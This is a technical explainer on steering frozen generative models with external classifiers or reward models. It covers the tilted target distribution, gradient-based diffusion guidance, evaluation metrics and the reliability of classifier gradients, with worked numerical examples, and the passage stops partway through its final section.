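# Steering a frozen generative model with an external classifier: what classifier guidance can and cannot ensure

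## Frozen generators, external classifiers and the target of steering

A generative model is a program that has learned a probability distribution from examples, such as images or sentences, and can draw new samples from it. Classifier guidance steers such a model with a second program, which rates the partly formed output during sampling. Each rating shifts the next sampling step toward what a user asked for. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used the method to make an image generator outperform the best rivals at the time, and related methods exist for text. The wider family is called inference-time alignment, which *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) defines as generating samples with higher rewards without changing the pretrained model's weights.

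Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network, and a "frozen" model is one whose weights no longer change. The frozen model is also called the base model, and its output distribution, p(x), is called the base distribution. The program that does the rating is called the guide.

The usual reason to steer a generator rather than retrain it is to save computation. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, point out that retraining a diffusion model can take a lot of computation, while many steering methods need no training once a guide exists. Steering is also more flexible, because users can swap the guide or adjust its strength between samples, whereas fine-tuning produces a separate model for every setting, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking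 in Large Language Models*. However, every steered sample takes more computation to produce than an unsteered one. The two approaches can also be combined by steering a fine-tuned model.

### How the generators draw a sample

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training starts from a real image x₀ and adds random noise to it in many small steps. In the notation of Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, each step is

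xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) · xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ · wₙ

where βₙ is a number between 0 and 1 and wₙ is fresh Gaussian noise. After enough steps nothing of the image remains. Sampling runs in the opposite direction, from pure noise to a picture, and for that it needs the score function, the gradient of the log density of noisy images at each noise level: sₙ(x) = ∇ log pₙ(x). (It has nothing to do with the score a guide gives an output.) The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises its log density fastest. For a one-dimensional bell curve centred on 3 with variance 1, the score function is 3 − x, so at x = 5 it equals −2 and points back toward the centre. One sampling step then reads

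xₙ₋₁ = (xₙ + βₙ · sₙ(xₙ)) / √(1 − βₙ) + √βₙ · zₙ

with zₙ again fresh noise, which is why two runs produce two different pictures. The neural network's job is to estimate sₙ. In practice engineers train it to predict the noise ε inside a noisy image, which amounts to the same thing, because the score function equals −ε / √(1 − ᾱₙ), where ᾱₙ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step n. Dhariwal and Nichol took 250 such steps for most of their ImageNet pictures (ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes).

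A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as a probability distribution over whole token sequences, and that distribution factors into a chain:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler draws one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. The sampler doesn't change a token after drawing it, whereas a diffusion sampler revises the whole image at every step. In both procedures, a guide can intervene before the output is finished, but this requires a way to rate unfinished outputs.

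### Classifiers and reward models

A guide can be a classifier or a reward model. A classifier, trained on labelled examples, takes an output x and returns p(y|x), the probability that a label y ("corgi", "polite") fits it. A reward model returns a single number r(x) for how good the output is. Uehara and colleagues call steering by a classifier "conditioning" and steering by a reward model "alignment", and note that the literature often mixes the two.

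Nobody can say offhand that an image deserves 1.7, so reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two outputs, a and b, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers by assuming

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1. The difference is 1, so the probability of choosing a is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If the rewards were equal, it would be one half. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices probable by minimising the negative log of each choice's probability. In this example, a choice of a adds 0.31 to the loss and a choice of b adds 1.31.

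The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between rewards, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself, and adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore fixes the scores by requiring them to sum to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this reliance on differences as an assumption of the model, along with three others: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, and it doesn't matter who is choosing. Real data often violate these assumptions. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known studies of text in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time, so a single number averages over a good deal of disagreement.

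Image scorers are built the same way. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a series of them, from ImageReward and PickScore to the HPS models, that all fine-tune a pretrained vision-language model on people's choices between images. For its own dataset, annotators judged 95,000 pairs on whether the image follows the text and 117,000 on looks. Separating the two judgments seems wise, since an attractive image can still show the wrong thing.

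### What steering aims at

With a classifier as guide, Bayes' rule supplies the target:

p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y)

If 1% of the base model's images show corgis and the classifier is perfect, this distribution keeps all of those images in their original proportions and excludes the rest, so the corgis remain as varied as they were in the base model.

A reward model gives no probability, so the general target is the tilted distribution, the base distribution reweighted by the exponentiated score:

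p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

Here λ is the steering strength and Z is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add to one. Bayes' rule is a special case. Uehara and colleagues show that setting r(x) = log p(y|x) and λ = 1 gives p(x|y). With λ = 2, the classifier's probability is squared. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) works in the other direction and treats a reward model as a classifier. It introduces a yes-or-no label for whether an output has the desired property and assumes that the probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(λ · r(x)).

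The exponential may look arbitrary, but it is the unique answer to a reasonable question. Suppose one wants a distribution q with a high average score that also stays near the base. KL divergence measures the distance moved, in units called nats:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x))

It is zero when q and p agree and infinite if q gives any probability to an output that p rules out. Now choose q to maximise

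E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average under q. Substituting the definition of p_λ and rearranging turns this expression into (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p_λ). The choice of q has no effect on the left-hand term, and the divergence on the right is never negative and vanishes only at q = p_λ. So the tilted distribution is the best choice and the only one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for a finite set of outputs. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result more generally and traces the same formula through statistical physics, control theory and the fine-tuning of language models, whose researchers largely rediscovered it. (Notation varies: many papers write β or α for what is here 1/λ.)

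Dymetman also proves that the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base among all distributions with the same average score. This is arguably a better reason to use the formula, because it means that tilting reaches a given average while departing from the base model as little as possible, at least by this measure. The guarantee concerns the guide's score, and the user may care about something else.

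Korbak and colleagues show that without the KL term, the best distribution puts all its probability on the top-scoring output (or shares it among several if they tie), even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They prefer to interpret the target as the result of Bayesian updating, with the base model as prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. This interpretation separates choosing the wrong target from sampling badly from the right one.

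### Four possible outputs

Suppose an image model can produce only a few pictures, and a user wants one of a corgi at the seaside. For each picture, the table gives the guide's score, the base probability, and the tilted probability at two strengths.

| Output | Score r | Base | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: some dog on a lawn | 0 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.004 |
| B: a corgi on a lawn | 1 | 0.35 | 0.297 | 0.065 |
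| C: a corgi on a beach | 2 | 0.25 | 0.578 | 0.931 |
| D: a corgi on a surfboard | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | | 0.85 | 1.45 | 1.93 |
| KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| Effective number of outputs | | 2.95 | 2.55 | 1.30 |

For λ = 1, multiplying each base probability by e raised to its score gives 0.40, 0.951, 1.847 and 0. These sum to Z = 3.199, and dividing each by Z gives the column. The KL-penalised objective for this distribution is 1.45 − 0.29 = 1.16. Leaving the base unchanged would give an objective of 0.85, and putting all the probability on C would give only 0.61, because the KL penalty rises to 1.39 nats.

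Probability shifts toward the high-scoring outputs as λ grows. A convexity result in Dymetman's paper implies that the average score can never fall. Variety also shrinks here. The last row measures it as the exponential of the entropy, which equals 3 when three outputs are equally likely and 1 when a single output has all the probability. Unlike the rise in score, the loss of variety need not begin immediately. If the base probabilities of A, B and C had been 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, gentle steering would have made them more even, raising the effective number from 2.45 to 2.98 at λ = 1, but it would then have fallen to 1.57 at λ = 3.

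D has the highest score, but its probability stays at zero at any steering strength because reweighting multiplies the base probability, which is zero for D. Steering can therefore make rare outputs common, but it cannot produce outputs to which the base model gives zero probability. As λ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to C, the highest-scoring output that the base supports, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for the same formula.

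Neural networks seldom assign an output a probability of exactly zero, and steering can make a very rare output common. If the base model produced D once in a thousand samples, D would make up less than 2% of outputs at λ = 1 but about 60% at λ = 3. This is useful if D is the picture the user wanted, but if D is a glitch that the classifier scores too highly, most outputs at λ = 3 will be glitches.

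Real generators have far too many possible outputs to list in a table. Khalaf and colleagues explain that drawing even one token from the tilted distribution of a language model would require summing over every possible continuation of the text so far. Practical methods therefore all approximate the tilted distribution. Some adjust each step using a gradient or an estimate of the final score, while others draw many finished candidates and keep the best.

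### Measuring what comes out

One might want three things from a steered model. Fidelity is how closely each output resembles real data, diversity is how much of the variety in real data the outputs cover, and preference satisfaction is whether users get what they wanted.

The older image metrics blend fidelity and diversity. The Inception Score runs generated images through a classifier trained on ImageNet. As Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, describe it, the score is high when each image clearly belongs to few classes while the images together spread over many. It makes no comparison with real images, and it can stay high for a model that has memorised a small part of its training data. It also rests on classifier probabilities, so a method that pushes samples toward confident classification has a head start on it. Heusel and colleagues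 proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead. FID passes real and generated images through the same network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes the distance between the Gaussians from their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Lower is better. But a bad FID may come from ugly images or from monotonous ones, and the number gives no hint which.

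*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed measuring precision and recall separately, and Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) presented an improved version in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They turn 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into feature vectors and draw a sphere around each real one, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around generated ones. In their tests of the face generator StyleGAN, two setups had almost equal FID scores but clearly different precision. One made high-quality faces with less variety, while nearly all the images from the other were poor.

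These metrics deserve only moderate trust. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran the current fidelity and diversity metrics through simple checks with known answers, and every metric failed many of them. Recall can be misleading because a few generated samples can "cover" many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) corrects for this by pairing each generated sample with at most one real sample. In a test on data with seven clusters, the researchers gradually moved generated points from six clusters into the seventh. True coverage fell from 1 to 1/7, but several established metrics stayed high. Across the paper's controlled tests, the recall metric of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues was off by 0.21 on average, against 0.03 for the new one. Strong steering tends to crowd samples into a few regions, so a high recall figure for a strongly steered model is probably an overestimate. For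 text, researchers instead use perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model), entropy and the frequency of repetitions.

Preference satisfaction is harder to measure. The proxy reward, which is the average score the guide gives, is easy to compute, but what matters is the true reward, which is the quality the user cares about. The most direct way to estimate the true reward is to show people steered and unsteered outputs side by side and count how often they pick the steered one.

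Classifier guidance can improve samples on some measures and worsen them on others. When Dhariwal and Nichol raised the guidance scale of a class-conditional ImageNet model from 1 to 10, precision rose from 0.82 to 0.88 and the Inception Score from 187 to 284, but recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32 and FID worsened from 4.59 to 9.11. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one needs a single convincing picture or a varied set. When they guided a model that had no class information of its own at a scale of 1, the classifier gave the samples about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but the pictures did not look like that class on inspection.

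Strong guidance can also raise a proxy score while image quality falls. *Guidance Matters* (2026) studied classifier-free guidance, which steers using the generator itself instead of an external classifier. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the score from the preference model HPS v2 rose from 31.45 to 32.60 as the guidance scale increased from 5.5 to 20, even as image quality began to degrade. The paper's explanation is that people like vivid colours, so models trained on their choices reward saturation, including the garish kind that excessive guidance produces. Because this bias is in the scorer, it should inflate the score of any steering method that oversaturates images. Scores from PickScore and an aesthetics predictor did not show the same steady rise with guidance scale, so the choice of scorer alone can decide whether excessive guidance looks like a success.

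## Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient

Sampling from p(x|y) requires an estimate of how well the label y fits the image, but the image is noisy until the last step, and ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradient to shift each sampling step. The idea came from earlier work by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, and Dhariwal and Nichol applied it to ImageNet. Later methods of this kind mostly change one part of their 2021 procedure, so this section describes it in full.

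### The classifier and the derivation

The classifier trains on images with the same mix of noise levels as the diffusion model's training images, and it receives the noise level n along with each image. It learns p(y|xₙ), the probability that the noisy image xₙ came from a picture of class y. The correct probability is close to 1 in 1,000 for every ImageNet class when the noise is heavy, and it can approach 1 for a single class as the noise decreases. Dhariwal and Nichol built the classifier from the half of their diffusion network that shrinks the image, with a classification layer on top. They also cropped the training images at random to reduce overfitting.

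Each unguided step draws xₙ₋₁ from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, both supplied by the diffusion model. Steering requires a draw that also takes the label into account, and by Bayes' rule its distribution is

p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ, y) = p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) · p(y | xₙ₋₁, xₙ) / p(y | xₙ)

The noising process adds noise without regard to the label. So xₙ is just a noisier copy of xₙ₋₁ and holds no further information about y, which means that p(y | xₙ₋₁, xₙ) equals p(y | xₙ₋₁). The denominator is the same for every candidate xₙ₋₁. That leaves

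p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ, y) ∝ p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) · p(y | xₙ₋₁)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the target distribution in miniature, with one small sampling step in place of the whole image.

Nobody can sample from this product directly, because the second factor is a neural network. But one step changes the image very little, and over so short a distance a straight line approximates the classifier's log-probability well. Let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) at x = μ. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

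log p(y | x) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (x − μ)ᵀ g

The log of the Gaussian is −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) plus a constant. Adding the two and completing the square yields

−½ (x − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σg) + constant

which is the log of a Gaussian with the same covariance and with mean μ + Σg. All the classifier does to a step, then, is shift its mean by Σg. The approximation needs the log-probability to curve little across the width of the Gaussian, a reasonable assumption when sampling takes many steps and Σ is small.

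Dhariwal and Nichol also multiply the shift by a gradient scale s, so the mean becomes μ + sΣg. Since s · ∇ log p(y|x) is the gradient of log p(y|x)ˢ, this amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier assigns two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, it weights the first 3 times as heavily as the second at s = 1, and about 59,000 times as heavily at s = 10.

### The algorithm

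1. Choose a label y and a scale s, and draw an image of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on the current image xₙ to get μ and Σ.
3. Run the classifier on xₙ, take the log-probability of y, and backpropagate to the pixels to get the gradient g.
4. Draw xₙ₋₁ from the Gaussian with mean μ + sΣg and covariance Σ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains, and return the image.

The derivation uses the classifier's gradient at μ, but the published algorithm takes it at xₙ. The two points are close when the steps are small.

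Some samplers add no fresh noise. The best known is DDIM, which Dhariwal and Nichol used when they wanted fewer than 50 steps. Here Σ is zero, so a shift of sΣg would do nothing, and the guidance has to enter through the score function instead. The score function of p(x) · p(y|x)ˢ is the sum of the model's own score function, −ε / √(1 − ᾱₙ), and s times the classifier's gradient. Writing this sum as the score function of a single, corrected noise prediction ε̂ gives

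ε̂ = ε − s · √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ∇ log p(y | xₙ)

and the sampler then proceeds as usual with ε̂ in place of ε:

xₙ₋₁ = √ᾱₙ₋₁ · [(xₙ − √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₙ] + √(1 − ᾱₙ₋₁) · ε̂

The expression in square brackets is the model's current guess at the finished image. The guided ImageNet model reached an FID of 5.44 with 25 such steps, compared with 4.59 with 250 random steps.

### A one-dimensional example

Let the base distribution be a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the classifier's log-probability be −(x − 2)²/2 plus a constant, so that it peaks at x = 2. The idealised target at scale s is then proportional to

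exp(−x²/2 − s(x − 2)²/2)

This is another bell curve, with mean 2s/(1 + s) and variance 1/(1 + s).

| Scale s | Mean | Variance | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 2.40 |

At s = 1 the samples centre halfway between what the base model usually produces and what the classifier rates highest. At s = 10 they sit almost on the classifier's peak and have lost 91% of their variance. Most of the movement in the mean comes early. Going from 1 to 10 adds 0.82 to the mean and quadruples the KL divergence. (The algorithm itself does not quite reach this target when s differs from 1, because sharpening a classifier of noisy images is not the same as adding noise to a sharpened distribution.)

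The same numbers show how accurate the Taylor expansion is. Suppose that at some step μ = 0.5 and Σ = 0.01, and that the classifier has the formula above at this noise level. The gradient at μ is 1.5, so at s = 1 the mean shifts by 0.015, less than a sixth of the random noise's standard deviation of 0.1. Guidance works because the small shifts are consistently in the same direction, while the noise largely averages out. Multiplying the two curves exactly would give a shift of 0.01485, so the approximation is 1% too large. At s = 10, the approximate shift is 0.15 and the exact shift is 0.136, an error of 10%. The derivation's assumption that the expansion is accurate is therefore less reliable at high scales.

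### The ImageNet results

Dhariwal and Nichol tested the method on 256×256 ImageNet images with two diffusion models, an unconditional one trained only on images and a conditional one trained on images and their class labels.

| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
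| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the conditional model, precision rises and recall falls at every increase in scale. FID is best at an intermediate scale because it penalises both malformed pictures and missing variety. The one-dimensional version of FID adds the squared difference in means to the squared difference in standard deviations. In the one-dimensional example, if real pictures of the class had mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, it would be 2.5 without guidance, 0.29 at s = 1, zero at s = 3 and 0.14 at s = 10. Below s = 3 the samples' mean is too low and their spread too wide, while above it the mean is too high and the spread too narrow. The conditional ImageNet model seems to reach its best FID at a scale below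 10. The unconditional model may not have reached its best FID by 10, but three settings are too few to tell.

Sharpening the diffusion model's own distribution, without a classifier, can't trade variety for quality as guidance does. Dhariwal and Nichol tried it by shrinking the noise in each step and by scaling up the score function, and got smooth, blurry images with both low precision and low recall. They also checked whether guidance was pushing the model to reproduce its training photographs. For a handful of samples, the nearest photographs were clearly different pictures.

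### What went wrong at a scale of 1

By Bayes' rule, an unconditional model guided by a perfect classifier needs a guidance scale of exactly 1. In practice, a scale of 1 produced the worst results in the table, and the images did not show the requested class even though the classifier gave that class a probability of about 50%.

With 1,000 classes, the classifier's probability for any one class would average around 0.1% on unguided samples, so guidance had raised it about 500-fold, to 50%. That number alone would have made guidance look like a great success. If it had been accurate, about half the pictures should have shown the class.

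The target distribution was not at fault. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that guiding an unconditional model at scale w + 1 should in theory give the same result as guiding a conditional model at scale w, because

p(x) · p(y|x)ʷ⁺¹ ∝ p(x|y) · p(y|x)ʷ

With w = 0, the unconditional model guided at scale 1 and the conditional model without guidance target the same distribution, but their FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94, respectively. A network of this kind can evidently produce much better images of the requested classes, so the loss in quality must come from the classifier, the unconditional model or the way the sampler combines them.

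*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) argues that a low scale is too weak to move samples out of regions where the classes overlap, while a large scale with a well-trained classifier can keep samples out of those regions altogether. This explains why a larger scale helps, but it explains less well why a scale that is correct in theory should be too weak. One possible cause is the classifier's gradient, which ordinary classifier training does not constrain, as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes.

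Dhariwal and Nichol addressed the problem by raising the scale. At 10, the classifier's probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures matched the class much more consistently. But the best scale for their conditional models varied with picture size, from 0.5 at 128 pixels to 1 at 256 and 4 at 512. Cutting the number of steps to 25 raised the best value at 256 pixels to 2.5. The effect also varied between samples. When they kept the noise fixed and raised the scale from 0 to 5.5, some pictures changed drastically and others hardly at all.

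### Guidance without a noise-trained classifier

Most networks that would make useful guides, such as face recognisers or preference models, come trained on clean pictures and give no meaningful gradient on noisy ones. In 2023, Bansal, Chu and colleagues, in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, got around this by changing what the guide receives. A noisy image is a mixture, xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε, so a diffusion model that predicts the noise also predicts the clean picture:

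x̂₀ = (xₙ − √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε(xₙ)) / √ᾱₙ

The DDIM sampler already computes this guess, which is the term in square brackets. The guide scores x̂₀, and backpropagation carries the gradient from the score through x̂₀ and the diffusion network to xₙ. This gradient replaces the noisy-image gradient in the algorithm. The guide does not have to be a classifier. For example, to generate a particular person's face, one can run a face recogniser on x̂₀ and on a reference photograph, and use the distance between their features as the loss.

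Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeDoM*, built a similar method and applied it to text, sketches, facial landmarks, segmentation maps (which label each region of a picture) and artistic styles. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that predicting the clean image first also made ordinary classifiers' gradients more meaningful, although too high a guidance scale still overpowered the diffusion process.

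The weakness of the shortcut is that x̂₀ is an average over all the clean pictures that could lie under the noise. Early in sampling this average is a blur, and the score of an average differs from the average of the scores. In the one-dimensional example the error can be worked out exactly. A correct classifier of noisy inputs has the gradient

√ᾱₙ · (2 − √ᾱₙ · xₙ) / (2 − ᾱₙ)

while the shortcut gives the same expression without the denominator. Its direction is right, but its push is too strong by a factor of 2 − ᾱₙ, which starts out close to 2 and falls to 1 as the noise disappears. For images the direction can be wrong as well, since the average of a dog facing left and a dog facing right is a picture of neither.

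Yu and colleagues had this kind of problem with varied data. With a diffusion model of human faces, 100 sampling steps were enough to meet the guide's condition, but with an ImageNet model and the prompt "orange", the pictures often had little to do with oranges. To fix this, they add noise after a guided step to return the image to its previous noise level, then repeat the step. They found that this matters only in the middle of sampling, when most of the content takes shape. Before that, x̂₀ is too blurred for useful guidance, and afterwards little can change.

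Bansal and colleagues repeat every step in this way, 8 times when the guide is CLIP (a network that measures how well an image fits a text) and 10 times when it is a segmentation network. They noticed that guidance sometimes produced a realistic picture that did not satisfy the request, and that strengthening the guidance made pictures unrealistic faster than the diffusion model could repair them. So they added what they call backward guidance, which takes several gradient steps on x̂₀ itself to find the change Δ that best satisfies the guide, then converts Δ into a corrected noise prediction, ε − √(ᾱₙ / (1 − ᾱₙ)) · Δ. No gradient passes through the diffusion network, so each of these steps takes less computation.

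More elaborate guidance does not always give better results. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward high scores from an aesthetics predictor. FreeDoM raised the score to 1.27 times that of the unguided model, and universal guidance, the more elaborate method, raised it to 1.26 times. FID, which they measured against the unguided model's own pictures, rose by 18% under FreeDoM and by 74% under universal guidance. Universal guidance moved much further from the base model without achieving a higher score than FreeDoM, at least on this task.

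### What each choice costs

| Choice | Training beforehand | Extra work at each sampling step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier | A new guide for every purpose | One forward and backward pass through the guide |
| Clean-image prediction | None, if a guide exists | A pass through the guide, then a backward pass through guide and generator |
| Clean-image prediction with repeated steps | None, if a guide exists | The same, several times over |
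| Backward guidance | None, if a guide exists | Several passes through the guide alone |

Training the classifier on noisy images takes far less compute than training the generator. For 256-pixel images, Dhariwal and Nichol spent 46 GPU-days on the classifier and 916 on the diffusion model, and the classifier had about a tenth as many parameters (54 million against 554 million). A classifier trained for 14 GPU-days did almost as well, with an FID of 6.68 instead of 6.49 when guiding a partly trained generator. The greater burden is repeating this training for each new guide, particularly a large one. Bansal and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had retrained CLIP on noisy images, and say that doing so takes a great deal of money and engineering work.

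Clean-image prediction adds computation at sampling time. On a consumer graphics card, Yu and colleagues' method took about 84 seconds to generate one 512-pixel image, while the published code for universal guidance took about 40 minutes. They concede that their method is still slower than those that train a guide or a conditional generator in advance. On varied data, it also has trouble with fine structure, such as an exact edge drawing, and it has trouble with conflicting conditions.

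Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, so a guide that expects pixels requires extra computation to run the decoder at every step. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) compared clean-image prediction with a guide trained to score noisy latents directly, using 1024-pixel pictures and a data-centre GPU. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, clean-image prediction took 54.5 seconds and 43.9 GB of memory per picture, while the noisy-latent guide took 17.8 seconds and 18.9 GB. With FLUX.1-dev, another generator, the times were 43.6 and 9.9 seconds.

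Steering can also work without gradients during sampling. *General and Efficient Steering of Unconditional Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper, uses example images to compute in advance a correction for the early, noisy steps and a direction inside the generator's network that separates the wanted examples from others. In its tests on ImageNet and three other datasets, adding these during sampling gave higher target accuracy than gradient-based methods and was much faster. However, the user needs suitable examples, which a reward model alone would not supply.

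### Clean-image prediction in flow models

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are flow models, close relatives of diffusion models. They mix picture and noise in a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, where t runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), and the network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀. The clean-image prediction is then simply

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ)

and the rest of the shortcut carries over unchanged.

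Kim used it to steer both generators toward several reward models in turn and recorded other scores not used in the steering. When the preference model HPS v2 guided Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its own score rose from 0.286 to 0.361 and all five other measures improved slightly. When CLIP was the guide, its score rose from 28.8 to 34.3, but PickScore, ImageReward, the aesthetics score and GenEval (an automated check that the picture contains the requested objects) all fell. When HPS v2 guided FLUX.1-dev, its score rose but every other measure fell, so a guide that helps one generator may harm another.

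Kim also compared the shortcut with the guide trained on noisy latents, a descendant of the 2021 classifier, and found that both are least accurate when the noise is heavy. The shortcut fails there because x̂₀ averages over very different pictures. The trained guide fails because its training pictures come from a dataset rather than the generator, so when the noisy latent reveals little, its gradient reflects the average picture in that dataset. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a single guided step raised the HPS v2 score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise with either method. Both methods are therefore weaker in the early steps, which settle the picture's overall layout.

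Kim's remedy is a compromise between the shortcut, which looks ahead all the way to a clean picture, and ordinary noise-trained guidance, which doesn't look ahead at all. The sampler looks ahead to a state with 60% of the current noise, the trained guide scores that state, and backpropagation carries the gradient back to the current one. This beat both alternatives on the guide's own score for all three generators and all three reward models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it took 30.4 seconds per picture, and a variant with a small extra network took 15.4 seconds.

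How well the shortcut works may also depend on what the generator learned to predict. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares networks that predict the noise, the velocity or the clean picture. Recovering x̂₀ from a noise prediction requires dividing by the share of picture in the mixture, which multiplies any error by t/(1 − t). This factor is 9 at 90% noise (t = 0.9) and 99 at 99% noise. For a velocity prediction the factor is t, which never exceeds 1, and a prediction of the clean picture needs no conversion. These factors somewhat exaggerate the difference, because noise is easy to predict when the image is almost entirely noise.

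Their best-controlled experiment compared three networks that differed only in what they predicted. The data were points on two crossing lines, placed in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, compared with 21.5% when it predicted velocity and 0.5% when it predicted noise.

Lee and Lee then steered full-size ImageNet generators toward 143 bird species, using one classifier as the guide and a separate one to check the results. They chose settings at which the checking classifier recognised the requested species in about 26.6% of each generator's pictures, then measured FID against real photographs of the species. The clean-picture model scored 32.9, a velocity model 34.7 and a noise model 38.1, so the generators differed in realism or variety despite their equal accuracy. With stronger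 guidance, the noise model overtook the clean-picture model on accuracy (29.6% against 26.0%), but its pictures repeated similar poses and dark backgrounds. The fairest comparison is between the velocity and noise models, which share an architecture, because the clean-picture model differs from both in size and design.

The accuracy figures are low in absolute terms. The generators already received the broader bird class as a label, and the 143 species fall into 30 such classes. An unguided generator could therefore have produced the right species up to 21% of the time (30/143), if all its birds belonged to species on the list. If the unguided generators came close to that limit, the gradient may have added only a few percentage points.

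## Choosing a classifier whose gradient can be trusted

Guidance uses only the gradient of the classifier's log-probability with respect to the image, but ordinary training optimizes only the accuracy of the probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. Its average equals a constant plus the conditional KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted label probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over images. A low loss therefore means the probabilities are accurate, but by itself implies nothing about how they change when the image changes slightly.

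### Accurate probabilities with wrong gradients

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove that the two can come apart for almost any data in which the label is sometimes uncertain. The idea is to add a fine ripple to the correct answer. In one dimension, with a ripple of height δ and frequency 1/δ, the classifier becomes

log p̂(y|x) = log p(y|x) + δ · sin(x/δ)

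The error in the log-probability, δ sin(x/δ), is never more than δ. Differentiating it multiplies the amplitude δ by the frequency 1/δ, so the slope error is cos(x/δ). However small δ is, the slope error swings between −1 and 1, and its mean square stays at about one half.

For the one-dimensional classifier from the previous section, the correct slope is 2 − x, which is 0.5 at x = 1.5. With δ = 0.001, the rippled classifier's probabilities are right to within 0.1%, but near that point its slope varies between −0.5 and 1.5 within a distance of 0.007, so in places it points away from the class. With a faster ripple, of frequency 1/δ², the slope error grows without limit as the error in the probabilities shrinks to zero.

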